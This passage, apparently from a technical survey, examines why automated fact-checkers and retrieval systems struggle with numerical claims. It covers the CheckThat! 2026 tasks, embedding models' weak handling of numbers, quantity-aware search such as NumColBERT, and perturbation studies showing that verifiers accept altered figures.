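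The 2026 competition added a second test: choosing among several attempts at the same problem. The organisers had GPT-4o mini write 20 reasoning traces for each claim in the training and validation sets, varying its randomness setting so that the traces differed. Each trace is a written argument that ends in a verdict. Teams had to train a verifier to rank the traces, then derive a verdict from the best ones. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* cites as background *Think Right, Not More*, a 2025 paper by four of the same researchers about using a verifier called VerifierFC to choose among several reasoning paths for a numerical claim. The idea is that a model that is often wrong on its first attempt may be right on some of the others, so choosing well could improve the verdicts without a better model.

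The competition scores this ranking by Recall@5, usually defined as the share of a claim's correct traces that appear in the top five. Low scores can be misleading, because if all 20 traces are correct, even a perfect ranking scores only 25%. A trace counts as correct if it leads to the right label, even if its reasoning is poor. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026), the official description, includes a sample claim about a photograph, and the only number in the claim is how many people surround the subject. The sample lists 15 verdicts, nine "False" and six "Conflicting", and the correct label is "Conflicting", so a majority vote would be wrong. But according to many of the traces, no evidence about the photograph was available, so the six that reached "Conflicting" got credit for what was really a guess. A verifier for technical answers should abstain when it lacks evidence, but the task has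 no label for abstaining.

Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, entered this competition with a 7-billion-parameter model originally trained for mathematics. It scored 58.98 in macro-F1 and 24.77 in Recall@5 on the English test set. They also built a much simpler model from word frequencies and counts of the numbers that the claim, evidence and trace had in common. Its macro-F1 was almost the same, at 58.78, but it ranked the traces less well. So reaching these verdicts probably doesn't require much mathematics.

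Sinha and Shrestha then tried splitting claims, which made the results worse. A small language model divided each claim into at most two sub-claims, the verifier scored these alongside the original, and the system averaged the scores. Macro-F1 fell from 58.98 to 55.79, and Recall@5 from 24.77 to 23.57. They attribute the drop to noise added by splitting.

The training labels are a likely source of that noise, because each sub-claim kept the label of the whole claim. Suppose a fact-checker had rated the battery answer's second sentence False because of the 46.2 kWh figure. The sub-claim that charging takes about 50 minutes is correct, but the verifier would be trained to label it False. The scores fit this explanation, since F1 fell from 72.42 to 64.68 on True claims and rose slightly on False claims.

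This result is compatible with the gains from ClaimDecomp. V and colleagues split claims to find evidence, then gave one verdict on the whole claim, while Sinha and Shrestha judged each part without having labels for the parts. Readers of a technical answer need to know which number is wrong, so a checker has to judge each number separately, and its training data would need a label for each one.

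### How well these claims resemble technical answers

The truth of many of these claims doesn't depend on the number. The 2025 guidelines classify a report that a man shot three people in a bar as numerical because the number of deaths is one of the things to verify. The truth of the Aerosmith claim depends on where the band got its title, and the film's date hardly matters. The correctness of the battery answer, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the values and how they relate to each other.

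The single label is also a poor fit. Most fact-checkers would probably rate the battery answer's second sentence "Conflicting", since the charging time is right and the grid energy is wrong. A verifier could match that label without knowing which of the two was wrong or by how much, and without producing the correct value or applying the tolerance.

Some of the claims need a calculation. The comparison between detention and school spending needs a ratio, and the claim about Modi's rally needs a subtraction. But the four categories don't separate these claims from the rest, so they give no way to score calculation by itself. V and colleagues mention explicit numerical reasoning only as future work.

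In QuanTemp, 58% of the claims are False and 19% are True, whereas most numbers in a reasonably good technical answer are correct. Even in FinGround, most of the claims that needed arithmetic had no error. A classifier that has learned to expect false claims would probably reject many correct claims in such answers.

Datasets of scientific claims are somewhat closer to technical answers. In their survey of earlier datasets, V and colleagues list SciTab (2023), which has 1,225 claims from computer-science papers, with tables as evidence, but they note that numbers are not its main focus. ClimateCheck, a 2026 competition, asks systems to check claims about the climate against 394,269 scientific abstracts. *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) describes the entry with the best verification score, 1.183 out of a possible 2 (the sum of F1 and Recall@5). The entry used an open model with 120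 billion parameters and no extra training to reach its verdicts. The competition doesn't concentrate on numerical claims, and an abstract seldom contains the data needed to recalculate a result.

The closest matches may be two datasets that weren't designed for general fact-checking. Hall and colleagues' accounting questions each require a sum with an exact answer, and Liu and colleagues' cancer claims come with the data needed to redo the analysis. Each set covers a single field, and neither includes everyday engineering calculations like those in the battery answer.

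## Why does search often fail to find evidence for a number?

A technical answer may contain a number that nobody has published, whereas professional fact-checkers mostly deal with public claims on subjects that other people have usually written about. Search programs also handle numbers poorly, so they can miss the right page even when it exists.

Keyword search methods such as BM25 match the words in a query, give more weight to rare ones, and treat "60" and "kWh" like any other words. Embedding search uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that represents a position in space. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and the search returns the passages closest to the query.

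Many systems combine the two methods and then reorder the results with a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate passage. The fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) collects up to 40 passages this way and passes at most eight to the model that gives the verdict.

### Values that no document states

No page gives the grid energy in the battery example, either as the answer's 46.2 kWh or as the correct 46.7 kWh. At best, a search can find the battery's capacity and a textbook formula.

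A search for the claim will still return something, because a ranking always has a top result. That result might be a page about another car whose battery holds 46.2 kWh, and a careless verifier could take the matching number as support. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for AI trading agents, guards against this by checking each number in an answer against the particular calculation the answer refers to, so the same value from a different run doesn't count. A calculated value needs evidence for every operand, and the formula has to produce the reported result.

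Search can also fail to find every operand of a calculated figure. In a four-week trial of the system built by Guo and colleagues, financial analysts reported 27 errors it had missed. In 56% of these cases, the claim was a calculated figure and the passages the system retrieved did not contain the evidence for its operands.

### One quantity, many spellings

Search can miss evidence for a number because the same quantity can be written in different ways. A document might give a battery's capacity as 60 kWh, 60,000 Wh or 216 MJ. *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (Almasian, Bruseva and Gertz, 2024) points out that search programs treat numbers and units like other text, although "6k" and "6,000" are the same number and "mph" and "miles per hour" are the same unit. Keyword search can't match these variants unless someone adds a rule for them.

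Search that uses embeddings can also miss matching quantities, even though embeddings are meant to capture meaning. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. The models handled unit conversions erratically, although "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" should ideally have almost the same embedding. In the two models they examined most closely, the embedding of 2.5 meters was closer to that of 7.5 meters than to that of 3 meters, probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. For 19 of the 24 models, similarity between numbers depended more on how they were written than on their size, and numbers as close as 999 and 1000 can have no digits in common.

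Converting values to a common form solves part of the problem. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research and writes it up, allows for percentages written as fractions and milliseconds written as seconds when it compares a claim with its evidence. But it already has the evidence by then, because the model that wrote the claim had to cite its source line in the experimental log.

### How much of a number an embedding keeps

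An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic. *RAGShield* (2026), a system for detecting altered figures in government documents, gives the example of changing "$15,000" to "$65,000". The document's topic stays the same, so its embedding hardly changes.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, measured this weakness with a test called EmbedNum-1K. They started with real questions about financial data and kept 545 that contained exactly one number and a "more than" or "less than" condition. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote an opposite version of each by switching "above" and "below". From the combined set, Deng and colleagues took 1,000 questions, half of each type. DeepSeek then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the right answer gives a stock's ratio as 220 and the wrong one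 gives it as 180. An embedding model passes if it places the question closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

The original set uses whole numbers from 1 to 999. Deng and colleagues also made 17 versions with other formats, such as decimals and percentages. They tested 13 models: five based on encoders (smaller language models such as RoBERTa), six on large language models, and two they class as commercial.

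The mean accuracy was 0.54. On the original set, the models scored between 50.6% and 53.7%, and a program that guessed on 1,000 questions would usually score between 47% and 53%. Some other formats were easier:

| Format | Example | Mean accuracy of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |
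| Tenths | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Hundredths | 0.08 | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that embedding models interpret 8% and 0.08 differently. Their evidence for this pair is indirect, because they compared accuracy on two versions of the test and did not measure how close "8%" and "0.08" are to each other. Average accuracy differs by only 1.4 points between the two formats, although the gap is larger for some models. Fin-E5, a model adapted to finance, scored 67.9% with percentages and 58.4% with hundredths. The results do show that a model's reliability can depend on how a number is written.

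On EmbedNum-1K, models based on large language models averaged 0.56 and those based on encoders averaged 0.51. Opitz and Michail found no such advantage, and the largest of their three Qwen models did slightly worse than the two smaller ones. Their test used bare measurements such as "5 meters", whereas EmbedNum-1K puts the number in a sentence and the model must judge whether it meets a condition. A larger model might handle the sentence better without representing the number any better.

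The rest of the sentence seems to make the number harder for models to use. When Deng and colleagues shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?", most models improved. Models also did much better on "above" questions than on "below" ones. This could simply be a preference for larger numbers, since a model that always chose the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring 50% overall.

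### What this means for a full search system

EmbedNum-1K is deliberately artificial. Two real documents rarely differ by only one number, and the test doesn't cover arithmetic or passages longer than a sentence. It also tests only embeddings, while a full system may add keyword search and a reranker, so an accuracy of 0.54 doesn't measure how often such a system finds the right evidence.

For many looked-up values, this weakness does little harm. Suppose an answer gives a battery's capacity as 60 kWh, but the data sheet lists 58 kWh. The verifier needs to find that data sheet, and a search will find it just as easily with an embedding that barely reflects the number. A search that strongly favoured matching numbers could be worse, because it would tend to return pages that agree with the claim rather than the data sheet that contradicts it.

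The weakness matters when a number identifies the right document or passage. For example, the same car may come with a 60 kWh or a 77 kWh battery, and a test report may give its range at both −10 °C and 20 °C. The passages about each battery or temperature will be almost identical except for the numbers.

A reranker can help here because it compares the query and the passage directly, but it can only reorder passages that the first search has found. Standard rerankers may also not be good enough. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) tested two rerankers, neither trained for the task, on questions whose answers depend on a qualifier. On the hardest questions in three datasets, the better reranker chose the right answer 35 to 51 percentage points less often than the paper's own method, which uses a large language model.

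### The right kind of figure for the wrong case

A search may also find a figure for the right quantity but the wrong year, population, unit or test condition. An electric car, for example, often has both a gross battery capacity and a smaller usable capacity, and a page may call either one "the battery capacity".

Searches for financial figures often go wrong because of dates. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of AI agents that look up company data, 43% of errors came from confusing one period with another. The share was 63% for the best agent, perhaps because it made fewer errors of other kinds. One question asked what revenue the software company Domo had forecast for the first quarter of its 2022 financial year, as of 11 March 2021. The low end of the forecast was $56.5 million. Agents often looked up the quarter itself and found $60 million, a forecast Domo made later. Both are real forecasts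 for the same quarter, so only the announcement date shows which one answers the question.

Two figures in one sentence can cause the same problem. Almasian and colleagues describe a search for an iPhone XR costing less than €200. One misleading result lists the iPhone XR at €236.50 and a Samsung phone at €132. It mentions the right phone and contains a price below €200, but that price is for the Samsung. This is partly why the claim record needs the object and the conditions, which the verifier has to compare with the evidence before it compares the values.

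### Search methods that take account of quantities

The simplest fix is to store the numbers separately. Almasian and colleagues use a program to extract every value and unit from a collection of sentences, convert them to a standard form and put them in a separate index. The system then scores each sentence on how well its words match the query and how well its quantities match, and adds the two scores.

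FinQuant and MedQuant test search systems on queries that contain a numerical condition, such as a price below a certain amount. FinQuant has 420 queries about 306,291 sentences from news articles, and MedQuant has 210 queries about 153,252 sentences from medical records. The main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant sentences appear near the top of the first ten results. Adding a quantity score to ColBERT, an embedding search program, raised its nDCG@10 from 0.27 to 0.56 on FinQuant and from 0.24 to 0.37 on MedQuant. Before the change, ColBERT's first 100 results already included 70% of the relevant FinQuant sentences, so much of the problem was that it ranked them too low.

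However, this method depends on the extraction program, and any number it misses has no quantity score. Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, instead train ColBERT itself to give numbers more weight. ColBERT makes a separate embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). It matches each token in the query with the most similar token in the document and adds up these similarities:

S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ),

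where qᵢ is the embedding of a token in the query and dⱼ the embedding of a token in the document. A number usually takes up only one or two tokens. A document can therefore score well by matching all the other words, even if its number is wrong.

NumColBERT adds two small neural networks on the query side. The first estimates the probability that each token belongs to a numerical expression. If that probability is above 0.5, the second multiplies the token's embedding by a learned factor between 0 and the number of tokens in the query. In a ten-token query, a number could count up to ten times as much as an ordinary word. The factor can also reduce the weight of numbers that set no condition, such as the "11" in "iPhone 11". The document index keeps ColBERT's usual format, so existing software for fast ColBERT searches still works.

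Training minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L_ret + 0.05 L_cont + 0.05 L_det + 0.05 L_prop.

L_ret is the usual ranking loss, which teaches the model to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. L_det trains the network that detects numbers. L_prop makes the model predict the number's unit, its size in scientific notation, and whether the query asks for an equal, larger or smaller value. L_cont, the contrastive loss, pulls the query's number towards a set P of suitable documents and pushes it away from the others. For one query it is

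L_cont = −(1/|P|) Σ_{D in P} log [exp(s(D)/0.02) ÷ Σ_{D′} exp(s(D′)/0.02)],

where s(D) is the highest similarity between the query's number and any token in document D, and D′ runs over all the documents in the training batch.

NumColBERT did better than ordinary ColBERT with the same kind of fine-tuning, and about as well as DeepQuant, an earlier system that extracts quantities and scores them separately:

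| System | FinQuant, nDCG@10 | MedQuant, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a reranker | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ColBERT, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ColBERT with a separate quantity score, as rerun by Fujimaki and Kato | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| DeepQuant | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

On FinQuant, removing the learned factor lowered NumColBERT's score from 0.592 to 0.545, and removing the contrastive loss lowered it to 0.522. The best choice for P was every document with the right unit, whether or not its value met the condition, but the differences between choices were not statistically significant. The contrastive loss may therefore help mainly with units. Fujimaki and Kato suggest that the model could be learning to compare values from the ranking loss.

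These gains come with some loss of performance on ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a large set of general web queries, NumColBERT scored 0.268 after training on FinQuant alone, compared with 0.376 for ColBERT. Training on both datasets raised its MS MARCO score to 0.356 and left its FinQuant score almost unchanged. NumColBERT is still weak on "less than" conditions.

This kind of search would help a verifier find the right battery size or test temperature. But neither fix can find a value that no document states, and Fujimaki and Kato leave arithmetic to future work.

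### Searching for each operand

To check a calculated value, a verifier has to search for the operands instead of the result. Guo and colleagues' system does this with 47 templates for common financial formulas. It works out which formula a claim implies, looks up each operand in the tables of a company filing and recalculates the figure. Table search is particularly important for this. Without it, the share of unsupported claims in the system's answers rose from 3.8% to 10.6% on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports.

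An AI agent can also plan the searches itself, using the result of one to write the next. Pavlíček and colleagues built such an agent for general claims. To check whether the founder of a company called Acme was born in France, the agent finds the founder's name, then the town where she was born, then the country the town is in. A program checks each answer against a quotation from the source before using it in the next query. A verifier could check the 240 kg in the battery answer similarly, by identifying the cell and then finding its energy density.

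It is not clear how much searching in several steps helps in practice. Pavlíček and colleagues compared single searches with several multi-step methods, including an agent that chose its own search tools, on 293 claims. When they replaced small collections of relevant passages with full ones, such as the whole of Wikipedia, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. None of the multi-step methods recovered this loss. But the claims were not specifically numerical, and the model was fairly small (9 billion parameters). Splitting claims into queries did improve the evidence that V and colleagues collected for QuanTemp++. The case for searching in steps is also stronger for calculated values, because a single search for the result will often find nothing useful.

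### "Not found" does not mean "false"

A failed search is evidence against a number only if the search would probably have succeeded had the number been correct. If an answer cites a data sheet for a voltage of 400 V, and the complete data sheet has no such figure, the claim is probably wrong. But if the correct value is 46.7 kWh and no source states it, searches for 46.7 kWh and 46.2 kWh will both fail, so the failures can't be used to tell which is right.

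Some systems nevertheless treat missing evidence as a negative result. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a method for judging whether an AI agent's work meets a list of criteria, rejects a claim if it cannot retrieve the cited source, and marks any criterion still undecided at the end as unmet. This is reasonable when, for example, the agent has to prove that it sent an email. ScientistOne similarly drops any claim its writing model has marked as unsourced. Such rules would remove correct calculations from the battery answer.

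Suppose the model had given the correct grid energy, and the verifier's documents contained only the three looked-up values: 60 kWh, 400 V and 250 Wh/kg. A verifier that rejected every number it could not find would reject the other four of the seven numbers it has to check, although all four are right. Its treatment of the grid energy would depend entirely on its rule for missing evidence:

| What the verifier does when it finds no page with the value | Correct value, 46.7 kWh | Wrong value, 46.2 kWh |
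|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | false reject | rejected |
| Accepts it | accepted | false accept |
| Abstains | no verdict | no verdict |
| Finds the operands and recalculates | accepted | rejected if the tolerance is below 1% |

Only the last method distinguishes the two values. A verifier that must abstain should record which operand is missing so that someone can look for it. It should also check that the evidence really is missing. In one test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, although it had already retrieved all the evidence it needed for 33 of them.

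Guo and colleagues give claims with no relevant evidence a separate verdict, "unverifiable", and their system searches again before assigning it. But their main error rate includes both these claims and the ones the evidence contradicts, so a correct calculation can count as an error if the system fails to find its operands. The system also rewrites both kinds of claim. In a check of 300 rewritten claims, the rewriting had introduced a new error in 4.1%.

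## Why do verifiers accept wrong numbers when the right evidence is in front of them?

A verifier can accept a wrong number even when the correct one is in the text it has received. Better search would still prevent many wrong verdicts. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models judged claims 14 to 22 percentage points more accurately with gold evidence than with search results.

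### Changing the number and keeping the evidence

Researchers can test for this by changing only the number in a true claim and showing the model the evidence that supported the original. A verifier that compares the numbers should reject the altered claim. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, ran this test on QuanTemp's true claims. For evidence, they used text from fact-checking articles, with a median length of 535 words, and removed the verdict summary. They also dropped claims labeled Conflicting, so the models had to answer True or False.

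They altered the numbers in six ways. Three of these can produce either a claim that is still true or a false one, and the other three produce only claims that they label False:

| Alteration | Original | Still true | Labelled False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits become words) | "fell to 3.5%" | "fell to three point five percent" | "fell to thirty-five percent" |
| Approximation | "matched 50 years" | "matched about 50 years" | "matched about 5 years" |
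| Range | "over 30 million filed" | "over 25–35 million filed" | "over 10–15 million filed" |
| Random replacement | "fell by 12 points" | none | "fell by 47 points" |
| Negation | "quarterly earnings was 5%" | none | "quarterly earnings was -5%" |
| Masking | "rate of 3.5%" | none | "rate of ####" |

The next table gives the share of these newly false claims that each model rejected. The last row gives the share of unaltered true claims that each model accepted.

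| | Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 139 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| Numeration | 216 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 69.6% |
| Range | 190 | 93.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Random replacement | 216 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| Negation | 52 | 39.2% | 53.9% | 27.3% |
| Masking | 216 | 17.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| All altered claims | 1,029 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 62.8% |
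| Unaltered true claims accepted | 264 | 78.1% | 74.7% | 86.4% |

### What the 74% average hides

GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90% of random replacements but only 39% of negated numbers and 17% of masked ones. Masked claims make up about a fifth of the altered claims, so they lower the average a lot.

A masked claim probably shouldn't count as false. "A rate of ####" states no value, so the evidence can't contradict it. A verifier should abstain, but the models had no such option. Aarnes and Setty acknowledge that masking differs from the other alterations because it makes a claim false by omission. Labeling these claims false makes some practical sense, since a verifier shouldn't confirm a figure that isn't there. Still, a model that answers True has not accepted a wrong number. Without the masked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would have rejected about 87% of the altered claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash about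 88%. A program could also catch masked claims without a language model, because the value field of the claim record would be empty.

Negation is a real error in technical answers, where −10 °C and 10 °C are very different test conditions. But the result is based on 52 claims, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 39% is 20 correct verdicts out of 51. A minus sign is also easy to mistake for a dash in ordinary prose.

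Aarnes and Setty ran each model once, so the tiny difference between the two averages is not meaningful. They also excluded outputs that did not follow the required format, which made up about 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's outputs and 14% of Gemini's on the altered claims. Counting these as errors would lower the averages to roughly 72% and 63%. But an unreadable output is arguably closer to an abstention than to a false accept, so neither way of counting is clearly right.

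The last row of the table matters as much as the average. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, and a model that rejects claims readily will do well on any test made up of false ones. Suppose a set of technical answers contains 1,000 numbers, 900 of them correct. At its measured rates, excluding masked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would accept about 13 of the 100 wrong numbers and reject about 197 of the 900 correct ones. Rates on technical answers could differ considerably, but rejecting correct numbers may well be the larger practical problem.

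Newer models have not improved much on this test. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) used the same six alterations on nearly the same claims. GPT-5 rejected 89% of random replacements, 86% of wrong numbers written in words, 33% of negated numbers and 20% of masked ones. GPT-5.4 Pro is within a few points of GPT-5 on all of these except negation, where they differ by six points, but the sample is too small for that to mean much.

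### How models explain a mismatch away

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some idea of why they accept an altered claim. In the earlier study, Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B and found several recurring mistakes.

When a number was masked, the models often filled it in themselves. One claim was that a state government had spent more than a certain amount on vehicles in two years, with the amount hidden. Gemini found a figure of over $11 million in the evidence, used it to complete the claim, and marked the claim true because the evidence supported that figure. When a number was negated, the models often dismissed the minus sign as a typo.

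In other cases, a model detected the mismatch but treated it as unimportant. One altered claim put federal aid per reported Covid case at more than $330,000 in some states and only about $13,200 in New York. The evidence gave $300,000 and $12,000, so both figures were 10% too high. Gemini called the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". It had read the numbers correctly but applied a generous tolerance that wasn't in its instructions. Even if "about $13,200" could cover $12,000, "more than $330,000" is wrong when the figure is $300,000.

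These examples come only from errors that disappeared when the prompt contained warnings. The warnings were short examples, one for each alteration, such as a claim that Saturn has 789 moons next to evidence that it has 274. The warnings made the models stricter about everything. With reasoning switched on, Gemini rejected 88% of negated claims, up from 59%, but it accepted only 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%. Its acceptance of true claims that contained a rounded number and the word "about" also fell, from 68% to 58%.

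Other tests of language-model judges also find a tendency to accept answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the three best small models it tested as judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting an incorrect answer. That share depends partly on how many of the answers were incorrect, and the test covered general reasoning as well as mathematics.

Telling a model to look at the numbers doesn't guarantee that it will find errors. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small models on claims from scientific and clinical research. The prompt told them to pay close attention to numerical values, units and qualifiers such as "greater than". Of the 152 claims that the source contradicted, Qwen3 8B identified 80%, Llama 3.1 8B 39% and Mistral 7B 27%. Llama mostly answered that there was not enough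 evidence, while Mistral labelled 57 of the contradicted claims as supported. The study doesn't separate numerical errors from others, so it can't show how much the instruction helped.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a stricter rule. They accepted or rejected a claim only if a second, specialised model agreed, and otherwise answered "Not Enough Evidence". For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 verdicts and overturned 133 that had been right. The second model was weak on the clinical claims, so a better one might overturn fewer correct verdicts.

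### Matching the wording instead of the value

Training a model to check claims can make it much worse at noticing a changed number. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (that is, trained it further on this particular task) with a method called QLoRA. This method leaves each of the model's weight matrices W fixed and learns a small correction to it, so that the model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. They repeated the training with different sets of claims:

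| Training claims | Unaltered true claims accepted | Altered false claims rejected | Restated true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| Original claims only | 95.8% | 8.7% | 95.8% |
| Original claims and random replacements | 94.7% | 80.6% | 58.9% |
| Original claims and all six alterations | 93.2% | 97.7% | 91.4% |
| Altered claims only | 94.7% | 98.7% | 94.5% |

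Restated true claims are those in the "still true" column of the first table, such as "three point five percent" for 3.5%.

After training on the original claims alone, the model scored very well on unaltered claims but rejected less than 13% of altered claims of each kind. It accepted 96% of true claims and 91% of altered ones, so changing the number barely affected its verdicts. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model learned to confirm a claim's wording without checking the value. When the evidence repeats an original claim's wording, the number nearly always matches too, so the model can get the right answer without comparing the numbers.

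Adding altered claims to the training data removes this shortcut. The same sentence and evidence now appear with both labels, and the correct label depends only on the number. When trained on all six alterations, the model rejected 96% to 100% of each kind of altered claim.

The training must also include true claims that express numbers differently from the evidence. When the only altered claims were random replacements, the model accepted just 18% of true claims that gave a correct range, such as "25–35 million" for 30 million. It had apparently learned to treat a number as wrong if the evidence didn't contain it in the same form. Programs without a language model can make the same mistake. *VERITYGATE* (2026) compared the verdicts of a checker for model-written summaries of structured data with those of three human raters. On four items, the checker rejected values that all three raters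 accepted, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different strings.

A verifier that matches surface forms can therefore accept a wrong number when the rest of the sentence matches the evidence, and reject a correct number when the evidence writes it differently.

Some alterations need their own training examples. A model trained on every kind except masking rejected only 13% of masked claims, and one trained on every kind except numeration rejected 62% of wrong numbers written in words. Leaving out approximations or random replacements made little difference. The perfect score on masking after training probably means the model learned to reject any claim containing a row of # signs, which would not help with a technical answer.

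The masked claims also affect the comparison between small and large models. Aarnes and Setty report that even a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 88.4% on altered claims, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the masked claims, the small model would score about 85%, slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model would still lead with about 97%, although it had been trained on the kinds of alteration in the test and GPT-5.4 Pro had not.

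The improvement carried over to Spanish without fine-tuning on Spanish claims. The fine-tuned model rejected 97% of altered true claims from a CheckThat! test set. The untuned model rejected 74%, but this figure covers only the 175 of 717 claims for which it gave a readable verdict. Fine-tuning did not improve performance on true claims that stayed true, where both models scored about 79%.

### Near misses

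A number that is slightly wrong should be harder to catch than one that is absurd. Aarnes and Setty grouped altered claims by how far the new number was from the original, as a percentage of the original. The groups include claims that were false from the start, which models find easier, so the scores are higher than in the earlier tables:

| Distance from the original number | Untuned model, accuracy | Fine-tuned model, accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
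|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10% to 25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25% to 50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50% to 100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

Training helped most, in percentage points, when the numbers were close. Aarnes and Setty take this as evidence that the model was comparing quantities. They argue that if it had only learned to spot signs of editing, it would have improved equally at every distance, or most on the more conspicuous changes.

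The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The untuned model was already right 96.7% of the time on the largest changes, so it could gain at most 3.3 points there. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the share of errors that training removed. That share was smallest when the numbers were within 10% of each other.

The closest group is also too broad to be very informative about errors like the one in the battery answer, where 46.2 kWh is only 1% below the correct value. A model might catch most errors of 8% or 9% but miss nearly all errors of 1%.

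*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that a detector for errors in financial answers tended to miss answers whose text differed more from the correct one. It measured distance between the texts of whole answers, not the size of a numerical error, so the two results don't conflict.

### Treating "more than" as "close to"

In all these tests, the claim changes and the evidence stays the same. Aarnes and Setty then tried the reverse with VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. They used pairs in which the edit changes a number, so that one version supports the claim and the other contradicts it. Their measure, pair accuracy, is the share of pairs for which a model judges both versions correctly. A model that ignores the number will give the same verdict for both versions and get every pair wrong.

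The model fine-tuned on altered QuanTemp claims did far worse than the untuned one:

| Training data | Accuracy on single items | Pair accuracy | Pairs with a false accept | Pairs with a false reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| QuanTemp, with altered claims | 78.35% | 54.45% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

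Most of the additional errors were false accepts. In a typical case, a film had made $24.9 million according to the evidence, but the model accepted the claim that it had "grossed more than $25 million". The model checked whether the two numbers were approximately equal and ignored the words "more than".

The verifier's training explains why it accepts wrong numbers. The alterations that made a claim false moved its number away from the one in the evidence, while those that kept it true left the two numbers close, so a model could learn to accept a claim whenever they were close. One published example even rewards a model for ignoring the word "over". It changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed" and labels the result False, although if more than 30 million people filed, then more than 15 million did.

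Ordinary code can make the same error. $24.9 million and $25 million differ by about 0.4%, so a program that allowed a 0.5% difference and ignored the words "more than" would accept the claim.

Wrong numerical thresholds can be common in technical answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of model-written answers based on European heart-disease guidelines. Experts confirmed 59 distinct errors, and 25 of these were wrong numerical thresholds. The automatic verifier flagged 606 errors across four versions of the system, but 235 of these were the verifier's mistakes.

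Prompting only partly repaired the fine-tuned model. A prompt with instructions to extract, convert and compare the quantities step by step lowered its pair accuracy from 54.45% to 46.15%. A prompt describing the exact mistake, with invented examples, raised it to 69.16%, still well below the untuned model. Under every prompt, the fine-tuned model gave only a verdict, without writing out the steps. Aarnes and Setty suggest that fine-tuning had limited the model to one answer format and made it less able to follow instructions.

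Training on both datasets worked much better. The resulting model reached 97.15% pair accuracy on VitaminC and 98.20% accuracy on QuanTemp, slightly better on each than the model trained on that dataset alone. The model trained only on VitaminC scored just 80.86% on QuanTemp. Training programs often delete repeated claims, which here would have removed one example from nearly every pair, and with it the contrast the model was supposed to learn.

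The untuned model was better at comparing numbers than its VitaminC score suggests. It gave no readable verdict on 704 of the 11,887 items, which Aarnes and Setty counted as errors. On the remaining items it was right 96.68% of the time, not far below the jointly trained model's 98.25%. Unlike the fine-tuned models, it also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each item.

The same untuned model did much worse on QuanTemp, where it accepted about 30% of wrong numbers written in words. One likely reason is the length of the evidence. Each VitaminC item has a single sentence of evidence, with a median of 26 words, while a QuanTemp item has a passage about twenty times as long. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that length is the cause. But it would be easy to try giving a verifier only the sentence or table cell that contains the relevant figure,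 with its unit and conditions, before any fine-tuning.

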